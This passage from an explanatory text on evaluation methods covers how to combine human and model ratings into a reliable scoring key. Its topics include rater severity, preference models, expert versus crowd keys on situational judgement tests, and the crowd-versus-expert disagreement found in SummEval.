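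*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using such studies for language-model ratings, distinguishes two kinds of error. Relative error changes the order of the replies, while absolute error also includes anything that shifts all their scores up or down. For a key that only ranks replies,

relative error = 0.22 ÷ raters + 0.06 ÷ criteria + 0.28 ÷ (raters × criteria)

With 30 raters and three criteria, the relative error is about 0.030, so the reliability is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.030), or 0.84. Hiring 300 raters would increase it only to 0.88, because most of the error comes from the choice of criteria, and adding raters doesn't reduce that error. Keeping the 30 raters and using six criteria would increase it to 0.89.

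This calculation assumes that the three criteria are a sample of many that the team would accept. If the team cares about exactly these three, the 0.06 is not error but part of what the key should measure, such as the difference between warmth and respect in a warm but disrespectful reply. If the team needs the scores as well as the order, it has to count the other three sources as error too, which lowers the figure for 30 raters and three criteria to 0.76.

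*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing whole AI systems. If a judge favours one system, only more judges, not more test questions, will remove the favouritism. Each judge in the study also scored everything three times, because a single score can't separate a settled preference from a passing inconsistency. The empathy team could tell the two apart by asking some raters to score a few replies twice.

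Reliability can also differ between groups of outputs. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes earlier research on automated essay scoring in which struggling writers needed more tasks or more ratings than others. So the team's pilot should include replies similar in quality to those the team expects to grade.

### Means, medians and standardised scores

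The simplest key is the mean of each reply's scores. But combining the same scores differently can change which reply wins, even with only four raters and four replies.

| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Mean | Median | Standardised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.25 | 4 | 0.71 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.50 | 3 | 0.35 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | 3 | −0.35 |
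| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.50 | 2.5 | −0.71 |

The mean puts B first, although three of the four raters preferred A. Rater 4 uses the whole scale, while the others stay between 2 and 4, so Rater 4 has twice as much influence on the differences between replies.

To standardise the ratings, the team subtracts each rater's average from their scores and divides by that rater's standard deviation. Each rater's scores then have the same spread, and A comes first. Legree and colleagues list this among the methods of consensus scoring, to allow for people who use only part of the scale. It is risky when people rate different replies, because someone who happens to get the worst ones will look harsh. If a rater gives replies nearly the same score because they have no idea which is better, standardising also magnifies those small differences. The standardised scores are no longer on a scale of 1 to 5,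 so the team has to convert them back.

The median is the middle score, or halfway between the middle two. It puts A first as well, because it isn't affected by how far Rater 4 is from the others. This protects the key from people who click at random, but with few score levels the median produces ties, such as the one between B and C. It is also less precise than the mean if errors follow a bell curve, and a large panel then needs about 57% more raters to make up the difference.

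Whether Rater 4's score should count depends on why Rater 4 disagreed. If Rater 4 misread the scale, the median and the standardised mean are better. But A may be dismissive in a subtle way that only Rater 4 noticed, and then even the mean is too high. To guard against a similar problem, Kara and Işık averaged their surgeons' scores but also flagged any answer to which even one surgeon gave 2 or less out of 4 for accuracy or safety. They flagged two of the 90 answers. In both cases the other two surgeons disagreed, and nobody established that the answers were harmful. The team could likewise use an average for its key and send replies with a few very low scores to its specialists.

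### Correcting for harsh raters

When people score different replies, the many-facet Rasch model can estimate the quality of the replies and the severity of the raters together. For each pair of neighbouring scores, it assumes that

log(chance of the higher score ÷ chance of the lower score) = reply's quality − criterion's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for the higher score

Suppose a reply has a quality of 1 and the difficulty and threshold are 0. A rater of average severity (0) is then about 2.7 times as likely to give the higher score as the lower one, while a rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either. A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and each reply's fitted quality becomes its entry in the key. A 4 from a harsh rater therefore counts for more than a 4 from a lenient one.

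Raters need to score some of the same replies. If one group scores half of the replies and another group scores the other half, and the first group's scores are lower, nobody can tell whether that group is harsh or its replies are worse. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe three to five ratings per output as typical, but stress that how raters are linked through shared outputs matters too.

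In one application of the model, 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. The raters gave so many 7s out of 7 that weighted kappa was only 0.31 for coherence. By plain averages, the language model T5 wrote the best machine summaries. After correction for differences between raters, two language models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two happened to be scored by severe raters, including one who tended to stay in the middle of the scale.

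This illustrates how much harshness can matter, but the new ranking is uncertain. Many summaries had only one rater, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each source, so the corrected scores may not be on exactly the same scale. They call the work a proof of concept.

Fitting the model can also reveal a bad rating scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness. The language models agreed well on whether a comment called for violence (alpha = 0.758), but the fitted thresholds for the answers were out of order. It should take a more hateful comment to move a rating from "agree" to "strongly agree" than to reach "agree". When it doesn't, at least one answer is never the most likely, and the usual fix is to merge it with an adjacent answer.

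Correcting for severity doesn't make lay raters equivalent to experts, though. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. The resulting scores had a reliability of 0.86 and correlated 0.41 with the scores from a panel of seven model judges. Using only the experts' ratings raised the correlation to 0.69. The model judges could be wrong, so this doesn't prove that the crowdworkers were worse, but they clearly differed from the experts in more than severity.

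### Comparing replies instead of scoring them

Preference votes avoid severity altogether, since a harsh rater still has to pick a winner. The Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores by giving each reply a strength:

log(chance that A beats B ÷ chance that B beats A) = strength of A − strength of B

If A beats B in three votes out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and A is stronger by log 3, or about 1.1. If B beats C just as often, the odds of A beating C should be 9 to 1, even if nobody has compared them. A computer again finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The strengths are only relative, so the team would have to include some replies whose scores it already knows to use them as a key.

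Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, compared pairwise judgements with scores on a four-point scale for answers to search queries. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers on seven criteria, at about $0.06 per judgement, and a variant of Bradley-Terry turned their votes into grades. When the researchers removed the workers they estimated to be least competent, alpha was 0.41 for the pairs, compared with 0.21 for the scores after the same kind of correction. They conclude that comparing pairs is substantially more reliable.

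The advantage of pairwise votes over scores may be smaller for a team with a fixed budget. Six answers make 15 pairs, so five votes on each pair take 75 judgements, while five scores for each answer take 30. If the team used all 75 judgements for scores, each answer would get 12 or 13, and their average would have a reliability of about 0.77 by the Spearman-Brown formula. A fair test would compare the final grades from equal numbers of judgements.

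### Giving some raters more weight

All the methods so far give competent and incompetent raters similar weight. Several others estimate which raters are competent from the ratings alone.

Dawid-Skene is a method for labels, such as "dismissive" or "not dismissive", and proceeds as follows:

1. Take the majority's label for each reply as a first guess.
2. For each rater, count how often they give each label when the guess is "dismissive" and when it is "not dismissive".
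3. Recalculate the probability of each label for every reply, relying more on raters whose labels have been informative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

The method can learn from a biased rater. If someone calls nearly everything dismissive, their rare "not dismissive" ratings are much more informative than their "dismissive" ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) criticizes the method for ignoring differences between items, and adds terms for how difficult each item is and how easily people can guess it.

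Romney and colleagues pooled their students' answers using cultural consensus weighting, which gives more weight to raters whose agreement with the others suggests that they know more. For standardised scores, the best weight is proportional to *c*/(1 − *c*²), where *c* is a rater's estimated correlation with the truth. An expert with a *c* of 0.8 therefore gets nearly five times the weight of a novice with a *c* of 0.4.

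It isn't clear that such weights improve a reasonably large panel. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines the labels of eleven language models by simple majority vote. It cites earlier studies in which voting beat Dawid-Skene for 10 to 20 fairly good raters, because the more complicated method fitted noise. As a precaution, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used eight methods to combine six models' labels for 4,032 remarks by tutors, and reported the average accuracy against experts' labels.

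The team might also want to send replies with uncertain ratings to its specialists, but a vote's margin is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), the confidence implied by majority votes was off by about 12 percentage points on average across 21 large datasets. Recalibration reduced the error to about 2 points on the six large datasets with many ratings per item.

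### Agreement with the group, or agreement with experts

A more serious problem with estimating competence from agreement is that it can discount a rater who is right. In the table of four replies, Rater 4's scores correlate −0.57 with the average of the other three. Any method that rewards agreement will therefore give Rater 4 little or no weight, and reply A's score will rise from 3.25 to about 4. This improves the key if Rater 4 is careless, but makes it worse than a plain average if reply A is subtly dismissive and deserves a 1, because only Rater 4 noticed.

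The ratings are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can determine which is true. When most raters share a mistake, their agreement makes them look competent and makes the raters who know better look unreliable.

For this reason, a rise in agreement after weighting or filtering is weak evidence of a better key. When Gienapp and colleagues removed roughly the bottom quarter of their workers, alpha for the pairs rose from 0.19 to 0.41. But they had removed the people who fitted worst with the others, so we should expect a large rise. They also checked 30 difficult pairs with three experts from their own team and found no sign that the crowd had systematically failed. But the experts hardly agreed on those pairs either (alpha 0.03), so the check couldn't have shown much.

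*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally matched the majority of three human coders better than they matched the coders individually, but it also warns that the majority may have overruled a defensible minority reading. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric made model judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

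The team can solve this problem with seed items, which are replies that experts have already scored, mixed in with the rest so that raters don't know which they are. It weights each rater by their accuracy on the seeds, so someone who disagrees with the whole panel can still gain weight. If Rater 4's average squared error on the seeds is 0.5 and everyone else's is 2, weighting by the inverse of that error makes Rater 4 count for four times as much as each of the others. Reply A then gets 2.3 and reply B gets 4.1.

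Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-known method of this kind. Cooke developed it for experts who estimate uncertain quantities, for example in nuclear safety. The experts give ranges for seed questions with known answers. The model scores them on whether the true values fall inside their ranges as often as they should and on how narrow the ranges are. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the first score is too low. These weights gave the best overall result in 26 of 33 studies since 2006, and equal weights did so in three. Those comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results, but the weights also beat equal weighting in tests on separate questions.

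The empathy team can expect a somewhat less clear benefit. Its seeds have specialists' opinions instead of known answers, and they help only if they include the kinds of reply that mislead the panel. If none of the seeds were dismissive replies, Rater 4 would get no credit for noticing dismissiveness.

Small numbers of seeds also give unreliable weights. If a novice's scores truly correlate 0.4 with the experts', the estimate from 20 seeds has a standard error of about 0.19, so two equally good novices could easily get estimates of 0.2 and 0.6. The team would do better to use the seeds to drop the clearly worst raters and leave the others with fairly equal weights. It should also keep some of its 80 expert-scored replies out of the seeds to check the finished key.

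## Non-expert and expert keys compared on tests for people

Psychologists have tried the empathy team's idea on situational judgement tests, where they could compare a non-expert key with an expert key. A question might ask examinees to rate how appropriate various responses to a quarrel between two subordinates would be. These responses correspond to the team's chatbot replies. Psychologists score each examinee by how close their ratings come to the key.

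Two correlations measure how well the keys agree. The key correlation is between the experts' and the non-experts' average ratings of the responses. The score correlation is between the test scores that the same examinees earn under each key, and it tends to be higher. A team needs a high key correlation to rank replies, but the score correlation matters more for ranking graders, for example to choose between model judges.

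### Four tests with two keys each

Legree and colleagues report both correlations for four tests:

| Test | Experts | Non-experts | Key correlation | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' test | A small panel | 193 examinees | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sergeants' test | 88 | 1,891 examinees | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| MSCEIT (emotional intelligence) | 21 emotion researchers | 2,112 examinees | 0.91 | 0.98 |
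| Military leadership test | 50 lieutenant colonels | 355 cadets | 0.96 | Above 0.995 |

The supervisors' test, which came first, described 49 interpersonal problems and offered three to five solutions to each, 198 in all. Legree and colleagues expected the examinees' average ratings to give only a rough version of the experts' key, with a correlation between 0.40 and 0.60. They planned to improve it in rounds, each time picking out the more knowledgeable examinees and making a new key from their ratings. The correlation was 0.72, so they decided they didn't need the extra rounds.

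Much of the remaining gap may have come from random error in the experts' key, which was the average of only a few people. Legree and colleagues corrected for random error in both keys and estimated that, without it, they would have correlated at 0.95. If the average of 193 examinees was almost perfectly reliable, a correction this large implies that the experts' key had a reliability of only about 0.6. Legree and colleagues preferred the examinees' key because it was more reliable, but that doesn't rule out errors that the examinees shared.

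Random error explains less of the gap on the sergeants' test. Even if individual ratings correlated with each other at only 0.16, like those of the weak novices in the earlier examples, the average of 88 experts would have a reliability of 0.94, and the average of 1,891 examinees would have a reliability close to 1. If both groups had the same underlying opinions, their keys should then correlate at about 0.97, but they correlated at 0.89. So the groups probably disagreed systematically about some of the test's 362 actions, and adding more examinees would not have removed that disagreement.

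The MSCEIT's keys are the shares of each group that chose each answer, so the 0.91 is a correlation between the experts' shares and the public's. Individual experts agreed with each other more (kappa of 0.43) than individual examinees did (0.31 and 0.38 in two samples). Legree and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise mostly makes people more consistent without changing the average.

On all four tests, the score correlation is higher than the key correlation. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two examinees rate three ways of dealing with an employee who keeps arriving late, on a scale from 1 to 9:

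| Response | Experts' key | Non-experts' key | Sensible examinee | Careless examinee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the employee in private | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Ask a colleague for advice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Wait to see if it stops | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Total distance from the experts' key | | | 2 | 11 |
| Total distance from the non-experts' key | | | 2 | 11 |

The keys correlate at only 0.76 and rank the last two responses in opposite order, but each examinee gets the same score under both keys. Almost any reasonable key will separate sensible examinees from careless ones.

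Two very good examinees would be harder to rank. If one reproduced the experts' ratings exactly, their distance would be 0 from the experts' key and 4 from the non-experts' key. If the other reproduced the non-experts' ratings, those distances would be reversed. A score correlation of 0.95 in a mixed group is therefore weak evidence that the keys would rank the same examinees highest. The empathy team would face this problem if it had to choose between several strong model judges that all reject obviously cold replies.

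### What the weakest cadets got right

On the military leadership test, even the lowest-scoring cadets' average ratings still correlated strongly with the experts'. When Legree and colleagues split the cadets by score, the top quarter's average ratings correlated 0.95 with the lieutenant colonels', and the bottom quarter's correlated 0.85.

This is a surprisingly good result for the cadets who did worst on the test, but a quarter of the cadets is about 89 people, and averaging that many ratings leaves little random error. If the cadets shared no errors and the colonels' key were perfect, then by the Spearman-Brown formula each of these cadets would need to correlate only about 0.17 with the key for their average to reach 0.85.

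The worst quarter's averages covered a much narrower range than the colonels', though. Legree and colleagues fitted this line to them:

cadets' average = 3.98 + 0.30 × colonels' average

The weakest cadets gave about 4.6 to a response the colonels rated 2 and about 6.4 to one the colonels rated 8, so their ratings differed by less than two points where the colonels' differed by six.

Legree and colleagues attribute this to the cadets' errors, which pull the averages towards the middle of the scale. The line would fit if, as in the earlier example of a panel that partly guesses, 30% of the ratings matched the colonels' and the other 70% were guesses averaging 5.7. It would also fit if every weak cadet knew the right order but avoided extreme ratings, or if some of them had read the scale backwards. We can't tell from the averages alone which explanation is right.

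The exact slopes are a little doubtful. Legree and colleagues report a slope of 0.99 for all the cadets together, which would mean their averages were about as spread out as the colonels'. But a group's slope is the average of its quarters' slopes. With 1.00 for the best quarter and 0.30 for the worst, the middle half would need a slope of about 1.33, which would make its averages more spread out than the colonels'. The general pattern is probably real, though, because the best and worst quarters differ so much.

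The close match between cadets and colonels also has two possible explanations. The cadets may be good judges of leadership, or the colonels, who counted as experts because of their rank and an average of 18 years' service, may not be much better judges. The individual scores somewhat favour the colonels, who averaged 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the best quarter of the cadets. But the scores depend on agreement with a key, so they can't show whether the colonels are better leaders.

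### Keys from crowdworkers

Cadets at a military academy have chosen a career in the Army, so they are a favourable group for making a military key. *Can You Crowdsource Expertise?* (Brown, Grossenbacher and colleagues, 2021) tested crowdworkers, a less favourable group. The crowdworkers rated the responses on three situational judgement tests, written for medicine, communication and the military, and the resulting keys correlated with experts' keys at between 0.88 and 0.94.

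These figures are about as high as those for the sergeants' test and the MSCEIT, even though many crowdworkers had presumably never worked in the relevant field. One likely reason is that much of what these tests cover is common sense. For example, a person doesn't need medical training to know that a doctor shouldn't shout at a frightened patient.

When Brown and colleagues compared the ratings option by option, crowdworkers agreed with experts least on the medical test. The two groups classified 61% of its response options the same way, compared with 80% on the military test and 85% on the communication test. Legree and colleagues would expect this pattern, since people learn medicine largely through formal teaching. But the comparison included only one test from each field, so the medical test may simply have contained more borderline options.

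Crowdworkers with higher general mental ability or conscientiousness gave ratings closer to the experts'. Earlier research found a similar link with ability among people who take these tests. Quinn (2009), in *Source of Expertise in Scoring Key Development*, cites a meta-analysis in which scores on situational judgement tests had an average correlation of 0.46 with cognitive ability. The empathy team could therefore screen its raters with a short reasoning test, but averaging ratings would probably help more, because the crowd's average was closer to the experts' ratings than nearly all individual crowdworkers' ratings were.

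To find out how many raters a key needs, Brown and colleagues drew random groups of different sizes from their crowdworkers and compared each group's average with the experts' ratings. Groups of 30 to 40 were large enough to adequately estimate the experts' judgement on most items.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a similar answer. Suppose the average of an unlimited crowd would correlate 0.94 with the experts' key, and individual crowdworkers' ratings correlate 0.30 with each other. The average of forty raters would then correlate 0.91 with the key, so the team could gain at most 0.03 by hiring more.

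### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation of 0.94 sounds like near-perfect agreement, but it can coexist with serious disagreement about the responses that are hardest to judge. Here are two invented keys for eight responses, rated from 1 to 9:

| Response | Experts' key | Non-experts' key |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| B | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| C | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| D | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| E | 4.5 | 5.0 |
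| F | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| G | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| H | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The keys correlate at 0.94, although the non-experts put the four middling responses in exactly the reverse of the experts' order, and the correlation for those four alone is −1. The overall correlation is high because correlation gives most weight to responses far from the average, and both groups agree that A and B are good and that G and H are terrible.

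Test writers often include some obviously bad responses, and each one raises the correlation between the two keys. This probably happened with the medical test, where the keys correlated at 0.88 or more even though the crowd and the experts classified nearly four in ten responses differently.

Most keys will put some middling responses in the wrong order, but they won't reverse the order completely. Suppose the experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the two keys correlate at 0.94, and the differences between the keys follow a bell curve. The table gives the chance that the experts would reverse the non-experts' order of two responses, after the non-experts' key is converted to the experts' scale.

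| Gap between two responses on the non-experts' key | Chance that the experts' order is the reverse |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | About 1 in 3 |
| 1 point | About 1 in 5 |
| 4 points | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

How much this matters depends on the replies the empathy team grades. If the team wants to catch a chatbot that is sometimes rude, the four-point gaps matter most, and a key like this would work well. But current chatbots are rarely rude, so most of the replies may score within a point or two of each other. The same raters would then produce a lower correlation, and more of the team's rankings would be wrong.

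### Which key predicts performance better

So far, the experts' key has been the standard to match. Psychologists can also check both keys against job performance. If a key is good, people who score well under it should do better at the job. The correlation between test scores and job performance is called the test's predictive validity, and Quinn cites an estimate that it averages 0.34 for situational judgement tests.

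Two keys can produce very similar scores and still differ in predictive validity. If scores under the two keys correlate at *s*, and scores under the experts' key correlate with performance at *v*, the validity of the non-experts' key must lie within these limits:

*s* × *v* ± √((1 − *s*²) × (1 − *v*²))

If scores from the two keys correlate at 0.95 and the experts' key has a validity of 0.30, the non-experts' key could have a validity anywhere from −0.01 to 0.58. Values near either end would be very unusual, but a difference of 0.05 between the two keys' validities would not be. Only data on performance can show which key is better.

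Legree and colleagues have some data of this kind for keys made without experts. In one of their tests, soldiers estimated how much a driver should slow down in 14 different conditions, and the soldiers' own average served as the key. On average, they recommended slowing by about 15 miles per hour in snow and heavy traffic, and by about 8 when upset over family finances. Scores on this test and a similar one correlated at −0.11 to −0.20 with measures of crash involvement, so soldiers who scored higher tended to crash less. These correlations are small, but Legree and colleagues point out that crashes are hard to predict from any stable trait, including intelligence.

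A consensus key can therefore predict something that matters, but this doesn't prove that its ratings are right. In another test, Legree and colleagues asked Air Force recruits to continue patterns of Xs and Os that followed no rule. No continuation was correct, so they could only score recruits by their agreement with others, and the scores still correlated with general intelligence. More intelligent people may agree with the majority for reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct.

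The choice of key can make a large difference to predictive validity. *The Development of a Hybrid Scoring Key for a Situational Judgment Test* (Findlay, 2007) describes a study by Bergman, Drasgow and colleagues, *Scoring situational judgment tests*, which applied 11 keys to 181 university supervisors' answers on a video-based leadership test. The validities ranged from −0.03 to 0.32. Only three keys, including the experts' key, had a statistically significant relationship with leadership. But the keys differed in how they turned answers into scores as well as in whose judgement they used, so the range doesn't isolate the value of expertise.

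Quinn's master's thesis at Michigan State University compared separate keys for the same test from three groups: 28 graduate students, 28 resident advisers (students who look after others in university housing) and 33 undergraduates. The test had 36 situations in college life, with 189 possible responses. Quinn wanted to challenge the habit of choosing experts for convenience. He or she expected the graduate students to favour academic responses, the advisers to favour leadership and service, and the undergraduates to favour social life.

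The three groups mostly agreed. Quinn compared their ratings of 69 responses that clearly belonged to one of these categories. The ratings differed significantly on seven responses, and three of those differences partly fitted the predictions. Chance alone would produce three or four significant differences in 69 comparisons.

Quinn then used each key to score students who had taken the test when they entered university, and compared the scores with their later grades. For 1,867 students with four years of grades, scores from the undergraduates' key correlated 0.31 with their grade average, and scores from the other two keys correlated 0.29. None of the differences between keys was statistically significant, on grades or on any other outcome. The undergraduates' key had the weakest correlation with all five measures of leadership, but never by more than 0.06, and the measures came from overlapping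 groups of students.

This is good evidence that the three keys were interchangeable for predicting grades, but we can't learn much from it about expertise. The groups that made the keys had similar personalities and rated their own social skills about equally. All of them were also students, so even the undergraduates had direct experience of the subject. They were more like three groups of intermediate raters than like novices and experts.

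The groups differed somewhat in their reasons. Five people from each group thought aloud while they answered six of the questions. In every group, the most common reason for rejecting a response was that it wouldn't solve the problem. But the undergraduates were more likely to favour quick or easy responses, and the advisers were more likely to mention their own experience or human nature. With only 15 people, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the groups might disagree more on a test where the quick response was usually wrong.

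Martin-Raugh, Kochert and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Expertise in Scoring Situational Judgment Tests*, compared groups with a much larger gap in experience. Their test measured cross-cultural competence, and they made one key from crowdsourced novices, one from incumbents (people already doing the job) and one from highly trained and experienced experts. In a year-long study of 350 people, the experts' key predicted performance better than either of the others. Adding it to the incumbents' key also improved the prediction (incremental validity). Martin-Raugh and colleagues cautiously describe this as "some support" for the idea that such experts provide a meaningful gain.

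The experts' advantage could be small and still be detectable. If scores under two keys correlate at 0.95 and both have validities of about 0.30, a difference of roughly 0.03 between the validities would be statistically significant in a sample of 350. If the scores correlate at 0.88, the difference would need to be about 0.05.

The two studies are compatible if expertise helps mainly when experts know something that non-experts have had little chance to learn. Most students have seen what happens when people leave coursework until the last night, but fewer crowdworkers have seen a negotiation fail because somebody misread a foreign colleague's silence. The empathy team's replies probably include both kinds of case, so a key that works for everyday comforting may not work for a conversation about suicide.

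Whether better prediction justifies the cost of experts depends on the stakes. If an employer hires the top-scoring half of its applicants, raising the test's validity from 0.25 to 0.30 improves the average performance of those hired by only 0.04 standard deviations, which would hardly be noticeable in most jobs. Martin-Raugh and colleagues argue that experts may still be worth paying for in high-stakes work, where avoiding a few expensive mistakes could cover their cost.

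## Errors that non-experts share and averaging keeps

The damage that a shared error does to a key depends on the form it takes. Suppose four replies deserve scores from 1 to 4, and a panel so large that random error has vanished makes one of three shared errors:

| Reply | Deserved score | Constant shift | Compressed range | Item-specific error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
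| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

A panel with a constant shift scores every reply too high, or every reply too low, by the same amount. A panel with a compressed range ranks the replies correctly but avoids the ends of the scale. In the last column, the panel scores three replies correctly but overrates reply B, which is full of stock phrases, and so ranks it above reply C.

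Only the item-specific error changes which reply counts as better, but it doesn't look the worst on the usual statistics. The constant shift has a larger squared error, and the scores in the last column still correlate 0.83 with the deserved ones. A shift or a compressed range also matters if the empathy team needs exact scores, for example to reject every reply below 2.5. But the team can correct both with a conversion formula fitted to replies that experts have also scored. Such a formula keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't put reply B back below reply C.

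A compressed range of ratings is harmless to the ranking only if the panel is large. Compression shrinks the gaps between replies' scores, so if random error stays the same size, a small panel will put more pairs of replies in the wrong order.

### How a reliable key can be wrong

The novices in the earlier examples correlated 0.16 with each other, entirely because their scores all tracked the truth. Suppose instead that half of that agreement comes from item-specific errors that the novices share. Shifts and compression don't matter here because standardizing the scores removes them. The truth then accounts for 0.08 of the variance in each novice's scores, the shared errors for another 0.08, and random error for 0.84, as before. A single novice's correlation with the truth falls from 0.40 to the square root of 0.08, or 0.28.

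If the team adds up the scores of 30 such novices, the truth and the shared error grow in the same way, and each contributes a variance of 30² × 0.08 = 72. Random error contributes only 30 × 0.84 = 25.2. The reliability of the sum is (72 + 72)/169.2, or 0.85, the same as when the novices had no errors in common. But the truth accounts for only 72/169.2 of the variance, so the key's correlation with the truth is 0.65 instead of 0.92.

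In general,

key's correlation with the truth = √(share of agreement that comes from the truth × reliability)

The reliability can't exceed 1, so the shared error sets a limit that no panel size can lift:

| Share of agreement from shared error | Reliability, 30 raters | Correlation with truth, 30 raters | Limit for any number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| A quarter | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
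| Half | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Three quarters | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

If half of the agreement among raters came from shared error, the average of 300 raters' scores would correlate 0.70 with the truth, and averaging a million would raise that only to 0.71. A single expert whose scores correlate 0.8 with the truth would be more accurate than either average.

Recruiting different kinds of people can improve the key more than recruiting more people of the same kind. Suppose the team averages two very large panels, each with a limit of 0.71, and the errors shared within one panel are unrelated to those shared within the other. The errors partly cancel, and the combined key's correlation with the truth is 0.82. Two panels from the same website would probably share most of their errors, so combining them would help much less.

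Reliability is 0.85 in every row of the table, so the team can tell which row its key is in only by comparing the key with expert ratings. If the average of three specialists' ratings correlates 0.92 with the truth and the specialists don't share the novices' errors, that average should correlate with the key at 0.85 in the top row but only 0.60 in the third.

### A crowd that agreed with itself but not with experts

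The clearest evidence that this happens in practice comes from summaries of news articles. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected summaries of 100 articles from 16 automatic systems, 1,600 in all. Five crowdworkers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- coherence: the sentences build on one another
- consistency: the article supports every statement
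- fluency: the individual sentences are well written
- relevance: the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest

Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation and the third had written a thesis on it. The crowdworkers came from English-speaking countries and each had at least 10,000 approved tasks.

The crowdworkers agreed with each other moderately well, with an alpha of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts in their first round. A team that chose its panel by internal agreement would therefore have chosen the crowd. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five crowdworkers had a reliability of about 0.83 and the average of three experts about 0.68. If the two groups had been applying the same standard, their averages should have correlated at about 0.75. Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to 0. *HaRiM+* (2022), a later paper on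 scoring summaries automatically, plotted the two sets of averages against each other and also describes them as unrelated.

In a second round, the experts rechecked scores that were more than two points apart, and their alpha rose to 0.71. They could see one another's first scores, which Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled them towards the average. The 0.71 therefore does not measure how well experts agree when they work alone.

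Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these ratings one criterion at a time in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They compared the crowd's median score for each summary with the experts' median. They did the same for two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, which they had prompted to score the summaries. They also compared each expert with the median of the other two, which gives a rough ceiling for agreement with experts. The table shows alpha for each comparison.

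| Criterion | Crowd | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The negative alphas are the hardest to interpret and may not be the worst failures, because a constant shift in ratings alone can push alpha below 0. Suppose experts give nine summaries a 5 and one summary a 4, while a crowd gives the same nine a 4 and the last one a 3. The crowd ranks the summaries as the experts do and scores each one point lower, yet alpha, in the form that Haldar and colleagues use, is −0.53.

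Something similar happened with the models' fluency scores. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and the models mostly gave lower scores. But the models' unrounded scores had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' (0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5), so the models were partly right about which summaries were more fluent. Their scores may have been low because the prompt told them to penalise formatting problems and capitalisation errors. All the summaries were in lower case, so this penalty would have lowered every score by the same amount.

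The crowd may also have been too harsh on fluency and consistency. Its most common score was 4 on all four criteria. But a shift in scores can't explain the results on relevance, where the crowd's mean was similar to the experts' and alpha was still only 0.06. It also can't explain the correlation near 0 that Fabbri and colleagues found, because shifting or compressing scores doesn't change a correlation. The crowd must have ranked many summaries differently from the experts.

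Two examples from Fabbri and colleagues illustrate this. One summary clearly described how a guard at Buckingham Palace slipped on a manhole cover. Experts gave it 5.0 on every criterion, while the crowd's scores averaged 3.6. Another summary began with "the incident" in the Baltic Sea and never explained what the incident was. It averaged 2.3 from experts and 3.9 from the crowd, so the crowd preferred the summary that experts rated much lower. Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such reversals occur.

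This is a far worse result than the correlations of about 0.9 on situational judgement tests. One likely reason is effort. Common sense settles many of those tests' questions, but to score a summary for consistency people have to read the article and check each statement against it. The written definitions don't seem to have been the main problem, since two language models followed them much better than the crowd did on three criteria. (The models also had descriptions of each score level, and they may have met this public dataset in training.)

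The evidence is also limited to a single crowd on a single website. Five raters are few, but a larger crowd would hardly have helped. The ratings already had a reliability of 0.83, so removing all the remaining random error would raise any correlation with the experts by only about a tenth of its value, leaving it close to zero. The systems also date from 2017 to 2019 and made crude errors that current models rarely make. It isn't clear whether a crowd would do better or worse with current models, because a crowd that missed crude errors could easily miss subtle ones, but there are also fewer errors to miss.

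### The halo effect

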